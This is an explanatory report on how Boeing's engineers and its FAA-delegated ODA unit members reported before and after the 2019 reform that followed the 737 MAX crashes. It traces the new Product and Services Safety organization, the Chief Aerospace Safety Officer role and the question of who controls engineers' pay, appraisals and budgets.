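# Boeing's Product and Services Safety organization and the move of its engineers under the chief engineer

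## Delegated certification and Boeing's reporting lines before the 2019 reform

Boeing has three profit-making business units: Commercial Airplanes, which builds airliners; Defense, Space & Security; and Global Services. Within Commercial Airplanes, each model has its own program, a team responsible for its cost, schedule and deliveries. For years the leaders of these programs and business units also directed most of the company's engineers. In September 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing announced that all its engineers would instead report to the company's chief engineer, and that a new Product and Services Safety organization would take over safety work that had been spread across the company.

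Some Boeing employees approve designs and inspect finished aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, while Boeing pays their salaries. Whom they report to matters outside the company because an FAA approval is less reliable than it appears if a program manager can pressure them.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. Both aircraft carried the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. When that sensor gave false readings, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, more than 20 times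 on the Lion Air flight. Much of what the public knows about how MCAS was approved comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

### From a design to an aircraft in service

The FAA approves an airliner in two stages, the first of which covers only the design. The manufacturer, called the applicant, asks for a type certificate, the document by which the FAA approves a design. If the new model derives from an older one, the applicant asks for an amended certificate, as Boeing did for the MAX. The applicant draws up certification plans that explain how it will demonstrate compliance with the airworthiness rules, then carries out the analysis, ground tests and flight tests. According to a review committee that the Secretary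 of Transportation set up after the crashes, the applicant must *show* compliance and the FAA must *find* it. A finding is the government's judgment that the applicant has demonstrated compliance. When the findings are complete, the FAA issues the certificate, which it did for the first MAX model on March 8, 2017.

Inspectors, rather than the engineers who judge designs, carry out the second stage on every aircraft that leaves the factory. They check that the airframe matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation before it receives its airworthiness certificate. MCAS was a design fault, so even a perfectly built MAX had it. A missing bolt or a tool left in a fuel tank is a production fault, which design review would not catch.

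The FAA delegates some of this finding. Congress first allowed the government to delegate such work in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, which a panel of outside and agency experts completed in February 2024 under the certification reform law of 2020. The agency delegates because its staff is limited, aircraft have grown more complicated, and the people who know a product best usually work for its maker. Companies were meant to handle well-understood, low-risk items while FAA specialists concentrated on whatever was new or safety-critical.

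In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to FAA data cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. On the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before certification. Some of the material passed to Boeing was supposed to stay with the FAA. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA commissioned to examine the MAX's certification, found that the agency had first retained safety documents related to MCAS and then passed them to Boeing.

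The FAA also had few people to check the results. The same group counted 45 employees in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. They oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority. Each aircraft program had two FAA technical staff.

### The holder, the unit and the applicant

The legal instrument for this delegation is the Organization Designation Authorization, or ODA, by which the FAA allows a company to make certain findings and issue certain certificates on its behalf. The FAA created the program in 2005, and Boeing received its authorization in 2009. The company that receives one is the ODA holder, in this case Boeing as a whole. The ODA unit is the identifiable group inside the company that performs the delegated work, and each person in the group is a unit member. An engineering unit member approves designs or witnesses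 tests, while other unit members inspect aircraft. (Documents from the MAX years call the engineers "authorized representatives"; the job is the same.)

Boeing employees therefore act for both the applicant and the FAA. For example, an engineer on the 737 program might write a safety assessment of a flight-control system for Boeing, the applicant. A unit member, who is also a Boeing employee and quite possibly has an ordinary engineering job as well, then decides on the FAA's behalf whether the assessment complies. If the FAA has delegated the item, this may be the only independent review it gets before certification.

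The law addresses this conflict of interest by requiring independence. As the FAA's expert panel summarizes the regulation, a person who performs a delegated function is legally distinct from the ODA holder and must act independently of it. The holder must give unit members enough authority to do the work and ensure that neither conflicting duties nor other interference affects how they do it. Interference, or undue pressure, is therefore a violation by the company even when the unit member resists it.

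Boeing still provides the unit members' salary, benefits and supervision while the FAA oversees the company, which the House staff called an inherent conflict of interest. The arrangement before ODA had the same conflict in a milder form. The FAA then appointed individual engineers itself, as designated engineering representatives, and each had a regular contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appoints and manages the members, and company advisers stand between them and the FAA's specialists. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone. That is one person's recollection, but the transfer of appointment power from the FAA to Boeing is a matter of record.

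### What a reporting line controls

A reporting line is a set of powers over an employee, which a company can give to one person or divide among several. Five of these powers matter for safety work.

| Power | What the person who has it decides | How it can affect a safety finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Salary, bonus, stock, and rank in a layoff or furlough | An engineer who holds up a program may earn less or lose the job sooner |
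| Appraisal | The formal verdict on a year's work, and with it promotion | Being "helpful to the program" can become part of doing well |
| Assignment | Which tasks and projects a person gets, including entry to the ODA unit and removal from it | A member may review work he or she helped prepare, or may leave a project after raising trouble |
| Budget | Headcount, hours and test time | The review happens late, or with too few people |
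| Right to overrule | Whose technical judgment stands when two people disagree | The objection goes on file and the design goes ahead |

Only the right to overrule has to be used openly. The other four powers can influence a person without anyone giving an instruction, which makes them harder to police. Companies often divide these powers between "solid" and "dotted" reporting lines. The solid-line manager usually decides pay and appraisal, while the dotted-line manager gives technical guidance. If an engineer has a solid line to a program manager and a dotted line to a chief engineer, the program manager usually sets the engineer's pay.

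There are documented examples of several of these powers being used, or at least being available. The FAA's expert panel identified salary and furlough ranking as openings for retaliation that remained even after Boeing's later reforms. Work assignments could be a problem even without threats. A whistleblower named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to run conformity tests on engines for the FAA while also preparing General Electric engines to pass those same tests. In August 2021 Ian Won, then acting manager of the FAA's Boeing oversight office, wrote in a letter reported by Stars and Stripes (2021) that Boeing's organizational structure seemed to strongly influence how unit members were appointed and managed, and how the company let them do their work. He saw in it "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence."

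The table omits access to the regulator because no single supervisor controls it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that layers of Boeing procedure kept unit members from talking freely to the FAA's Boeing office. They could contact the office with technical questions to better understand a documented method of compliance, but for little else. A company could change every engineer's supervisor without changing such a rule.

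### Who held these powers before September 2019

Before the reform, Boeing's engineers reported mainly to the leaders of the aircraft programs and business units, and only secondarily to the company's chief engineer. Most of the powers in the table therefore lay with people whose success depended on delivering aircraft on time and within budget. This structure had a rationale, since a manager responsible for an aircraft wants control over the people who design it, and an engineer close to the program learns of problems early. The drawback is that when a technical concern conflicts with a delivery date, the same manager has to rule on both.

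On the MAX program, Michael Teal was both chief project engineer and deputy program manager, so the aircraft's top engineer was also second in command of the team that had to meet the schedule. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure learned that Boeing gave him restricted stock after the first flight in 2016 to thank him for keeping to that schedule. In March 2016, he and the program's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved the redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Committee staff concluded that Teal approved it without fully understanding the system. They do not attribute his decision to the stock, and it would be a stretch to do so, but the award is evidence that Boeing chose to reward its senior project engineer for meeting the schedule.

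The ODA, which did the delegated work of evaluating the airliners, had a similar arrangement. Its lead administrator, Beth Pasztor, was also vice president of safety, security and compliance at Commercial Airplanes, the business that sold the airliners.

By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, most of them over the company's slowness to fix or report known problems. Among other things, the FAA found that employees who should have been representing the agency were representing Boeing. A settlement that took effect on January 1, 2016, ended the investigations in return for $12 million, the threat of up to $24 million more, and a list of promised improvements. One clause provided that the people in the top two ODA posts "will not advocate" for Boeing, but it did not move those posts within the company. At the end of 2020 the FAA imposed additional penalties because,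 its administrator Steve Dickson said in a statement carried by HSToday, Boeing had not met all of its obligations under the settlement.

### How schedule pressure reached unit members

Senior officials on the MAX program kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Leverkuhn described it to House staff as an "excitement generator" and agreed that it was there to remind people of the schedule. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the regression testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money, and it considered cutting 8,000 more from the engineering flight simulator. The next year an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator like the one on the 787, which computes a speed that can serve as a check on the measured one. Managers refused because it would have cost money and might have required airlines to train pilots in a simulator, which the program had orders to avoid. In the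 table's terms, cutting the test hours was a use of the budget, and rejecting the indicator was a use of the right to overrule.

Unit members felt some of this pressure in their work for the FAA. Boeing surveyed the ODA unit in November 2016, at the height of MAX certification, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. More than 520 members took part. Of those who answered, 39 percent said they had felt undue pressure, four in five of them more than once. The survey also found that 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. In their comments, members mentioned heavy workload, the schedule, and confusion between their role for the FAA and their role as Boeing's subject-matter experts.

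The House staff describe the 39 percent in one passage as people who believed they had experienced undue pressure and in another as people who perceived "potential" undue pressure, which is a weaker claim. The sample was also self-selected, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. If the unit was about as large in 2016 as in 2019, roughly a third of it answered. Even if no one who skipped the survey felt any pressure, about 200 members reported it, or one in seven, which is a lot for a group with a legal duty to be independent.

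Teal and Leverkuhn both told House staff that they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, told the committee in October 2019 that 97 percent of respondents understood the process for reporting pressure. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Commercial Airplanes, pointed to regular training for managers on how to treat unit members, and to audits, including one by the FAA, which had accepted Boeing's follow-up. All of this may be true, but it does not address the 29 percent, who could understand the reporting process and still be afraid to use it.

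### What unit members knew and the FAA did not

The House staff also documented particular cases in which unit members had information about the MAX that never reached the FAA.

In the earliest case, at a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees worried that if they emphasized MCAS as a new function, the FAA might require more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, and a unit member concurred. Boeing disputes this reading. Its counsel told the committee in September 2020 that the team had simply agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The staff replied that he had left out the rest of the record, according to which Boeing would use the name internally but present the system externally as part of Speed Trim.

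In a second case, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than 10 seconds to respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation and found the resulting condition "catastrophic." Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds, so the result cast doubt on an assumption that made the design look acceptable. Four unit members knew of the result at some time between 2015 and 2018. The staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, and no specific rule required them to.

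The next two concerns were the closest to what later brought down both aircraft, a bad sensor reading followed by repeated MCAS activation. In 2015 a unit member asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble trimming the aircraft because MCAS kept reactivating, a unit member questioned whether airline pilots could cope with repeated activation. Colleagues largely dismissed the concern about faulty sensor data. They reviewed the concern about repeated activation, concluded that there was "No real requirement violation," and made minor adjustments. Neither concern went to the FAA.

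The last case concerns the second stage of approval, the check on built aircraft. An alert that warns pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree did not work on most of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this and kept delivering aircraft. The alert was not safety-critical, but it was part of the approved design, so each aircraft without a working alert did not conform to that design. A unit member who knew about the problem in 2017 did not tell the FAA.

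The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accepts that not all of this conduct broke FAA rules. The conduct is also less direct evidence about reporting lines than it first seems. The committee's staff do not base these cases on orders to keep quiet or threats to anyone's pay. Unit members who objected did so to colleagues, and they let the matter go when colleagues explained it away. Pressure from above could produce that behavior, but so could honest persuasion or a narrow idea of the job, in which a unit member checks compliance and leaves the rest to others. The staff put much of the blame on the lack of a duty to report and of a clear channel to the FAA, and a new boss would not provide either. A more independent boss might have made a difference after colleagues first dismissed a doubt, because the unit member then had nobody to take it to outside the group that wanted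 the aircraft certified.

In an audit published in February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing's ODA process and structure did not ensure that unit members were adequately independent. The audit also found that limitations in the FAA's guidance and certification processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The OIG doubted whether the FAA's oversight could identify the next high-risk problem at Boeing's ODA. It made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted them all.

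### The South Carolina penalties

The clearest case of a faulty reporting structure comes from Boeing's South Carolina plant and involves aircraft inspection. In August 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed two civil penalties totaling $1.25 million. The larger, for $1,066,655, concerned reporting lines and interference with ODA work. The agency alleged that between November 2017 and July 2019 employees in two ODA units reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA management positions, and that Boeing had failed to ensure that the ODA's administrators were in a position to represent the FAA's interests. It also alleged that managers outside the ODA put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with their work from September 2018 to May 2019.

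Here the improper reporting line and the interference occurred at the same plant, and the months of pressure all fell within the period of improper reporting. This is stronger evidence that one caused the other than anything in the MAX cases, though it is not proof.

The second penalty, for $184,522, concerned a single day, February 26, 2020, when Boeing allegedly failed to follow its quality-control processes and subjected unit members to undue pressure or interference during the airworthiness inspection of a 787-9. The improper reporting in the first case had ended seven months before, and Boeing had announced its engineering reform five months before, so inspectors could evidently be pressured even without the defective reporting structure.

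In both cases the FAA found that the unit members had done their duty anyway and made sure the aircraft conformed and were safe to fly before certificates were issued. Boeing settled the two cases at the end of December 2020 for $1.21 million, HSToday reported.

### Faults inside the FAA

Some of the failures in this period happened after a problem had reached the FAA, when FAA managers overruled the agency's specialists. These failures were unrelated to Boeing's reporting lines.

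The most striking example is the cable that moves the 737 MAX's rudder, which could be damaged by fragments from a burst engine. FAA rules require designers to minimize the danger from such fragments. In 2016 FAA managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design, but at least six of the agency's specialists refused to concur. A review panel concluded in January 2017 that the proposed method fell short of the minimum level of safety, and an oversight board agreed. The responsible manager replied that everyone had followed the rules and procedures, and the design was not changed. House staff counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise, including 13 technical experts and four managers.

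Two years later something similar happened with the 787, whose composite wings conduct lightning poorly. Boeing dropped the copper foil that protected part of the wing and built about 40 sets of wings without it before it had FAA approval. On February 22, 2019, the FAA's Boeing office rejected the change because of the risk that lightning would ignite the fuel. Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision on March 1.

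The earlier trouble with the 787's lithium batteries shows how the two kinds of fault can combine. According to G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to the committee, an FAA colleague proposed during certification that the batteries be enclosed in a steel container. FAA managers did not support the idea and chose to leave the decision to Boeing's ODA, which judged that the batteries complied without a container. A more independent ODA unit might have decided differently. The FAA required the container after two battery incidents grounded the fleet in January 2013.

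The FAA also failed to share information among its own offices. Its test pilots in Seattle knew about the 2016 redesign of MCAS because it affected flight tests they took part in. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing did not know, because Boeing had not updated the certification plans. The group that set pilot-training requirements did not know either, and it agreed to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual thinking the system was still the older, weaker version. Boeing's failure to tell them about the redesign was part of the cause.

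Between October 2019 and February 2020, the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research contractor, surveyed the FAA's aviation safety organization. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent of respondents thought that outside pressure, for instance from industry, interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 people surveyed across the organization replied, so the percentage may overstate how common this view was. One respondent said that when companies disliked a specialist's answer, they kept going up the chain until somebody gave them a different one.

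## The central safety organization and who it answers to

In April 2019, a month after the second crash, Boeing's board asked a group of its directors to review how the company designs and develops aircraft. Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral and nuclear submarine officer, chaired the group, which worked for five months. Boeing (2019) published the group's recommendations on September 25, after the full board adopted them.

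The directors wanted a new Product and Services Safety organization, led by its own vice president and reporting to senior management and the board. They wanted every engineer at Boeing, including those in the safety organization, to report to the chief engineer, and the chief engineer to report to the chief executive. The chief engineer would also review every report of an actual or possible safety problem. The directors also proposed that Boeing create a formal program for recording design lessons and work with the airlines to re-examine the assumptions about pilots used in flight deck design.

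In August the board had already created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee to oversee safety from design through maintenance. Giambastiani, the director who had led the review, became its chairman too, so he would also monitor how management acted on the review. The other members were Lynn Good, who ran Duke Energy, and Lawrence Kellner, a former head of Continental Airlines.

Muilenburg, the chief executive, announced the company's response on September 30. It followed the directors' recommendations closely, and he named Beth Pasztor to lead the new organization. The directors had also asked that the teams that certify military aircraft and provide "mission assurance" for space launches report to her, but the announcement by Boeing (2019) does not mention this. Some of that work seems to have been added later, since the executive who signed Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial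 Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) in April 2026 was its vice president for "Enterprise Safety and Mission Assurance."

### What Boeing put into the organization

The new organization took in the Accident Investigation Team, whose members help official investigators after a crash. This gave it the people who knew best how Boeing's designs had failed in service.

The organization also took over the safety review boards, where managers consider reports of possible safety problems. Boeing said in the same announcement that Pasztor would oversee the boards but that senior executives now led them, including the chief engineer and the chief executives of the business units. Her staff could make sure the boards discussed a problem, but the executives leading them still included those responsible for deliveries and profit.

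The ODA also moved out of Commercial Airplanes, along with Pasztor, who was already its lead administrator and continued to lead it. Boeing had held two authorizations, one for airliners and one for defense work. According to the FAA's expert panel, the agency approved their merger into a single system in 2019.

The organization was also to investigate complaints of undue pressure and safety concerns that employees raised anonymously. Many of these came through Speak Up, a reporting channel that Boeing launched in August 2019. The central staff did not handle every inquiry. The FAA's expert panel learned that managers with authority over pay and discipline might also have to investigate reports from within their own reporting chain. According to its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), Boeing has since stopped assigning reports to the filer's direct manager. The number of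 reports more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. That may reflect greater trust, but 2024 was also the year a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight and Boeing urged employees to speak up.

### Pasztor's two reporting lines

Pasztor reported jointly to Greg Hyslop, the chief engineer, and to the Aerospace Safety Committee. Boeing did not say in the announcement which of them set her pay or budget. Hyslop very likely had most of the powers of an ordinary supervisor, because a committee of three part-time directors is poorly suited to managing headcount.

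Pasztor now reported to Hyslop, who was outside the aircraft programs. This was a clear improvement on her old position in Commercial Airplanes. But the same reform put Hyslop in charge of all Boeing's engineers, so if Pasztor's staff found fault with a design, he would have to decide which of his own subordinates was right. She could take concerns to the committee without going through him, and its members had no designs to defend.

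The directors could question Hyslop and the chief executive and had some say over pay, though they could hardly rule on the details of a flight-control system. From the end of 2019, the board consulted the safety committee when it assessed executives' performance, according to the FAA's expert panel. The panel calculated that product safety made up only about 4 percent of the annual incentive award for 2022.

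### The Chief Aerospace Safety Officer

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to strengthen its internal safety oversight as part of a $2.5 billion settlement with the US Justice Department. Less than a week later Dave Calhoun, who had succeeded Muilenburg, created the post of Chief Aerospace Safety Officer and appointed Mike Delaney to it, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Creates Chief Safety Officer Job in Wake of Max Crashes* (2021). Delaney had headed engineering at Commercial Airplanes from 2010 to 2016, during much of the MAX's development.

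Delaney took charge of Product and Services Safety, along with a data-analysis group and a program called the Global Aviation Safety System. Xinhua's *Boeing names Mike Delaney as chief aerospace safety officer* (2021) also lists the Confident Travel Initiative, a campaign he had been running to reassure passengers about aircraft cabins during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Delaney reported to Hyslop and took over Pasztor's accountability to the board committee. Pasztor still headed Product and Services Safety, but under Delaney, so her organization was one step further from the directors than in 2019. However, Delaney, now its top executive, sat on Boeing's executive council, where Pasztor's post had not clearly entitled her to a seat.

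Boeing (2023) announced that from January 1, 2024, the chief engineer would report to a new chief operating officer, Stephanie Pope, who would also oversee the performance of the three business units. In 2019, the directors had asked for a chief engineer who reported directly to the chief executive. A safety concern that Delaney raised through the ordinary chain now passed through two executives before it reached Calhoun, and because one of them was responsible for business performance, the line to the board committee mattered more.

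Don Ruhmann succeeded Delaney in March 2025. He reports directly to the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, according to AviTrader's *Boeing appoints Don Ruhmann as Chief Aerospace Safety Officer*, and he remains accountable to the Aerospace Safety Committee. By January 2026 he had a staff of a little over 1,200, he said in Aerospace America's *Don Ruhmann, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer*. He was still in the post in November 2026.

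### Whether the office left the engineering function

Until 2025 the safety office clearly belonged to the engineering function. The FAA's expert panel described it as part of Engineering, Test & Technology, the company-wide organization run by the chief engineer. When Hyslop retired in 2023, Calhoun said in a Boeing statement that Delaney was among the people who would "lead our function."

Ruhmann's appointment changed the reporting line of one executive. The whole office appears to have moved with him, though this is an inference. A group normally reports through its head. Boeing's *Safety & Quality* lists Ruhmann among its executives with his own domain, Global Aerospace Safety, alongside the chief engineer's. An undated Boeing advertisement seeks a 777X safety engineer for an organization called Safety, Security, and Airworthiness, and Ruhmann told Aerospace America that all the safety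 engineers who do certification analysis are on his team.

The safety office still has ties to the engineering function. Since about 2020, Boeing has had a "functional chief engineer" for safety and airworthiness, who sets technical direction for that discipline. Another undated advertisement, on the job site Hiring Our Heroes, describes safety and airworthiness chiefs within Commercial Airplanes and a coordinator who acts for the "CPE office," probably the office of a chief project engineer. The chief engineer has therefore very likely lost command of the safety office, but many of its people still work with the programs day to day.

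Boeing's use of the word "independent" does not show when the office's reporting line changed. In the 2025 report, Ruhmann writes that "this independent office" dates from 2021, when its head reported to the chief engineer.

### Power to stop a design or a delivery

The tasks Boeing announced for the safety organization in 2019 were to review, investigate and oversee. Boeing has never publicly described the organization as having a veto. Others have authority over the result, and Boeing has been fairly explicit about who they are.

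Boeing runs its safety work through a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, rating the risk and checking that the remedy works. The Chief Aerospace Safety Officer's staff maintain this system. But according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2022* (2022), the chief executive is the system's "Accountable Executive" and has ultimate authority over safety performance.

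The presidents of Boeing's business units review the safety risks in their own units and the plans to reduce them, and decide whether a problem needs more money or work. They also choose which risks to raise with the chief executive at reviews held at least every two months, according to Boeing's *Global Sustainability Report* (2026). Seven years after the reform, the leaders of the profit-making businesses therefore still decide much of what reaches the chief executive through these reviews.

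The safety office reports to the board committee at each regular meeting and to the full board at least twice a year. Since 2023, Boeing has also had safety management boards inside the organizations that design, build and support its aircraft. Boeing says these boards can take a risk to the chief executive or the board committee. FAA staff attend the safety reviews, which the company has described as weekly, alongside the chief engineer, the presidents and program leaders. A program leader who dismisses a concern at a review does so in front of the regulator, which is probably a stronger restraint than any formal reporting line.

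Ruhmann's account of the 737 MAX production increase suggests how the office uses its influence. His staff worked with the program team to model how a higher rate would affect each process in building the aircraft, and examined the barriers that keep a defect from reaching the fleet. He called this work "the key to getting to rate." Unfavorable results would have given Ortberg or the FAA a reason to hold production down, but Ruhmann did not claim that he could have done so himself.

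The office has more leverage over a new design, because certification requires safety assessments and its engineers lead them. After the 737-10 made its last planned certification flight in July 2026, Boeing still had system safety assessments to complete, according to Airways' *Boeing Taps Ackerman to Review Aircraft Certification*. The office could therefore delay an aircraft by declining to finish an assessment. In September, though, it was the FAA that held up the 737-10's certification, over a software problem.

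Unit members can also refuse approval, but only on the FAA's behalf, so the safety chief cannot use their authority to block a design he objects to.

A decent argument for withholding a veto from the safety officer is that managers might otherwise treat safety as his job and push each decision until he objected. The person who sets the production rate should be responsible for the risk that comes with it. The FAA describes a safety management system as "a decision-maker's tool" and warns against treating it as separate from business decisions.

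That argument only works if business decisions go through the system, and in 2024 the FAA's expert panel found that Boeing had no detailed procedure for identifying which ones affect safety. Boeing may have written one since. Job cuts are an obvious candidate for such a review, and on November 9, 2026, Commercial Airplanes said it would cut 5 percent of its workforce to match a slower increase in output. The next day Ruhmann told a conference in Montreal that difficult safety information usually comes up first on the factory floor, and that managers who rely only on dashboards and reports can lose touch with it, according to Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026). A central office with no veto depends heavily on that information, but it is further from the floor than the program teams.

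### Safety assessments and the ODA under one executive

Ruhmann's engineers write, or lead the writing of, the documents Boeing uses to argue that an aircraft is safe. In a functional hazard assessment, they list the ways a function could fail and grade the consequences. In a system safety assessment, they then show that the design makes each failure rare enough for its severity. A member of the ODA unit may then have to judge these documents for the FAA. In 2024, the FAA's expert panel described that unit as part of the same safety office.

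Most unit members are probably not on Ruhmann's staff in the ordinary sense. The unit had more than 1,000 members in 2024, and his whole staff is about 1,200, apparently including some 150 pilots who work with airlines. If every unit member were on his staff, about 50 people would be left to do all of Boeing's safety assessments, accident investigations and data analysis. According to Boeing, unit members now report to engineering leaders with certification experience. The safety office more likely administers the unit and oversees how it works and complaints about pressure.

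Boeing said it put its safety teams under one leader to improve safety across the company and increase accountability, according to AviTrader. Ruhmann told Aerospace America that new technology brings new ways to fail, and that involving safety engineers from the start lets them shape the design and may avoid an expensive redesign later. A single office can also train engineers across programs in the same methods and use what accident investigators learn in the next safety assessment.

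The new structure also makes safety work more independent. According to the FAA's expert panel, Boeing separated both ODA administration and its Airplane Safety group from the design engineers and the business units in 2021. A program manager who wants a favorable hazard rating no longer supervises the person who writes it or the people who administer its review.

The risk is that the same executive now has an interest in both sides of the review. A late or weak assessment is a failure by Ruhmann's department, so a unit member who rejects one creates a problem for the executive whose office administers the unit. Even without an improper order, an administrator who knows that Ruhmann wants the 777-9's assessments finished may become less willing to support reviewers who send them back.

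People who use the same methods can also miss the same errors, such as the assumption about pilots' reaction times in the MAX assessments. Unit members now help write the design practices that Boeing's engineers follow. Boeing counts this as a benefit, and it probably does improve the designs. But a reviewer may later check a document against a method he or she helped write, and both the author and the reviewer would miss a flaw in that method.

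Complaints raise a similar difficulty because Product and Services Safety investigates undue pressure, and it would be investigating itself if a unit member accused someone in the safety office. Boeing added an ombudsperson for unit members in 2022, but the ombudsperson reports to the Chief Aerospace Safety Officer. The ombudsperson's twice-yearly reports to the board committee are the better safeguard.

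Ruhmann's career creates another conflict, which no change in reporting lines can remove. Until March 2025 he was vice president of development programs at Commercial Airplanes, where he oversaw new derivative aircraft from first offering to entry into service, according to Boeing's *Don Ruhmann*. His engineers are now completing safety assessments for aircraft whose development he used to run. He knows those aircraft better than an outsider could, but he also has more reason to believe their design is sound. Pasztor and Delaney had also come from Commercial Airplanes.

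Airways reported that in October 2026 Ortberg chose Doug Ackerman, Boeing's vice president of quality, to review the company's certification processes before it develops its next airliner. Ackerman is outside the office that leads the assessments and houses the ODA.

Both groups will always report ultimately to some common executive, even if only the chief executive. Boeing can choose how senior that executive is, and its reasons for combining its safety teams do not require that it be Ruhmann. Early involvement in design and the sharing of accident data are good reasons to put safety engineers, investigators and analysts together. The ODA had to be moved out of Commercial Airplanes, but Boeing could have put it under a separate executive with a separate line to the board committee.

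## Moving engineers from business units to the chief engineer

In September 2019 Greg Hyslop, until then Boeing's chief technology officer, became its chief engineer and took charge of about 50,000 engineers. He already had some authority over them. *Leading Change*, a 2017 WashU Engineering profile, describes him as overseeing some 45,000 engineers when he was chief technology officer. The reform mostly reversed the priority of two existing reporting lines, so that engineers reported primarily to the chief engineer and secondarily to their business units.

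Hyslop told investors at Boeing's *Investor Day* (2022) that every engineer now worked for another engineer, all the way up to him. Boeing had 58,000 engineers by then. The business units' chief engineers and the new chief technology officer reported directly to him. Howard McKenzie, the chief engineer of Commercial Airplanes, succeeded Hyslop in March 2023 and took charge of 57,000 engineers.

The directors who proposed the change wanted the chief engineer to concentrate on the engineering function and a senior leader under him to handle new technology. Boeing (2019) said Hyslop would focus on the "health and capability" of the function, which sounds more like staffing and training than ruling on a disputed design. Boeing described a broader job for McKenzie, who would oversee "all aspects of safety and technical integrity" of its products, as well as technology strategy and investment.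 Boeing has not published a rule on when the chief engineer can overrule a program.

### Which powers moved

Control of engineers' pay should have moved to the chief engineer along with solid-line reporting, but Boeing has not said who now decides raises or ranks engineers for layoffs. Its labor negotiations offer some evidence. The Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA) is a union that represents more than 16,000 Boeing employees, most of them engineers and scientists. Fortune (2020) reported that in February 2020 Calhoun let Hyslop speak for corporate leadership about the union's contract. Boeing's *SPEEA Contract Negotiations Media Fact Sheet*, issued for the 2026 talks, lists Ben Nimmergut, the functional chief engineer for Production Engineering, as the company's spokesman. Engineering executives therefore speak for Boeing about engineers' pay, but this does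 not prove that they control it.

Responsibility for appraisals should have moved too, but program managers apparently still influenced them in one case that SPEEA made public. Two engineers who worked with the ODA had forced managers on the 777 and 787 to resubmit work. According to the union's statement on Business Wire, the engineers' own manager later admitted that he had rated both of them poorly because the 777 and 787 managers asked him to. Boeing refused to change the ratings. One engineer quit and the other complained through Speak Up. The Columbian reported, also from the union's account, that Boeing's labor relations staff told him his complaint didn't meet the legal threshold for interference or the definition of retaliation. Boeing may be right about the law, but if the manager did admit this, program managers can still lower an engineer's rating if the engineer's own manager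 agrees to it.

Johnson (2019), in *Boeing aims to strengthen engineering oversight after panel review*, reported that the engineers' specific jobs would not change. An engineer designing flight controls for the 777X presumably went on designing them. The FAA's expert panel called Boeing a "matrix organization," in which an employee typically answers to a function for how the work is done and to a program for what the program needs. The function gained more say over engineers' assignments, but Boeing has not disclosed whether a program leader can still have someone removed from a project.

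The directors did not mention budget or schedule when they recommended the realignment, and Muilenburg did not say in his announcement that responsibility for either would move. The programs remained responsible for cost, schedule and delivery. Hyslop ran the company's central research organization and the group that tests its products, according to UNL Engineering's *Greg Hyslop*, so he did have money of his own. But Boeing has not said who pays for the hours that engineers spend on a particular aircraft. In many matrix companies, the program in effect pays the engineering function for those hours. If Boeing works this way, a program leader can still decline to pay for the analysis that would prove an engineer right, even without the power to cut that engineer's raise.

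The right to overrule moved in part, more through the procedures Boeing introduced over the next two years than through changes to the organization chart.

### Reports, design practices and reviews

Before the crashes, engineers met every week to debate possible safety problems, but Muilenburg did not receive regular reports on the meetings. By August 2019 he was getting detailed weekly reports, according to Johnson. The chief engineer now also saw every safety report. At the weekly safety reviews, he and the heads of the business units examined data trends and read what employees had submitted through Speak Up.

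This only helps with concerns that become reports. In 2024 the FAA's expert panel found that employees preferred to take safety issues to their own managers, who did not consistently enter them into the safety management system. Even under the new rule, Hyslop would not have seen the unit members' early doubts about MCAS unless somebody had written them up.

Design practices, which Boeing introduced in 2020, do more to limit a program's freedom. Each one records how the company has learned to do a particular engineering task, including lessons from earlier aircraft, and engineers in every business unit can look it up in a shared repository. Boeing had approved 1,172 of them by April 2022. Hyslop said there were more than 2,000 that November, and by 2025 there were more than 2,700.

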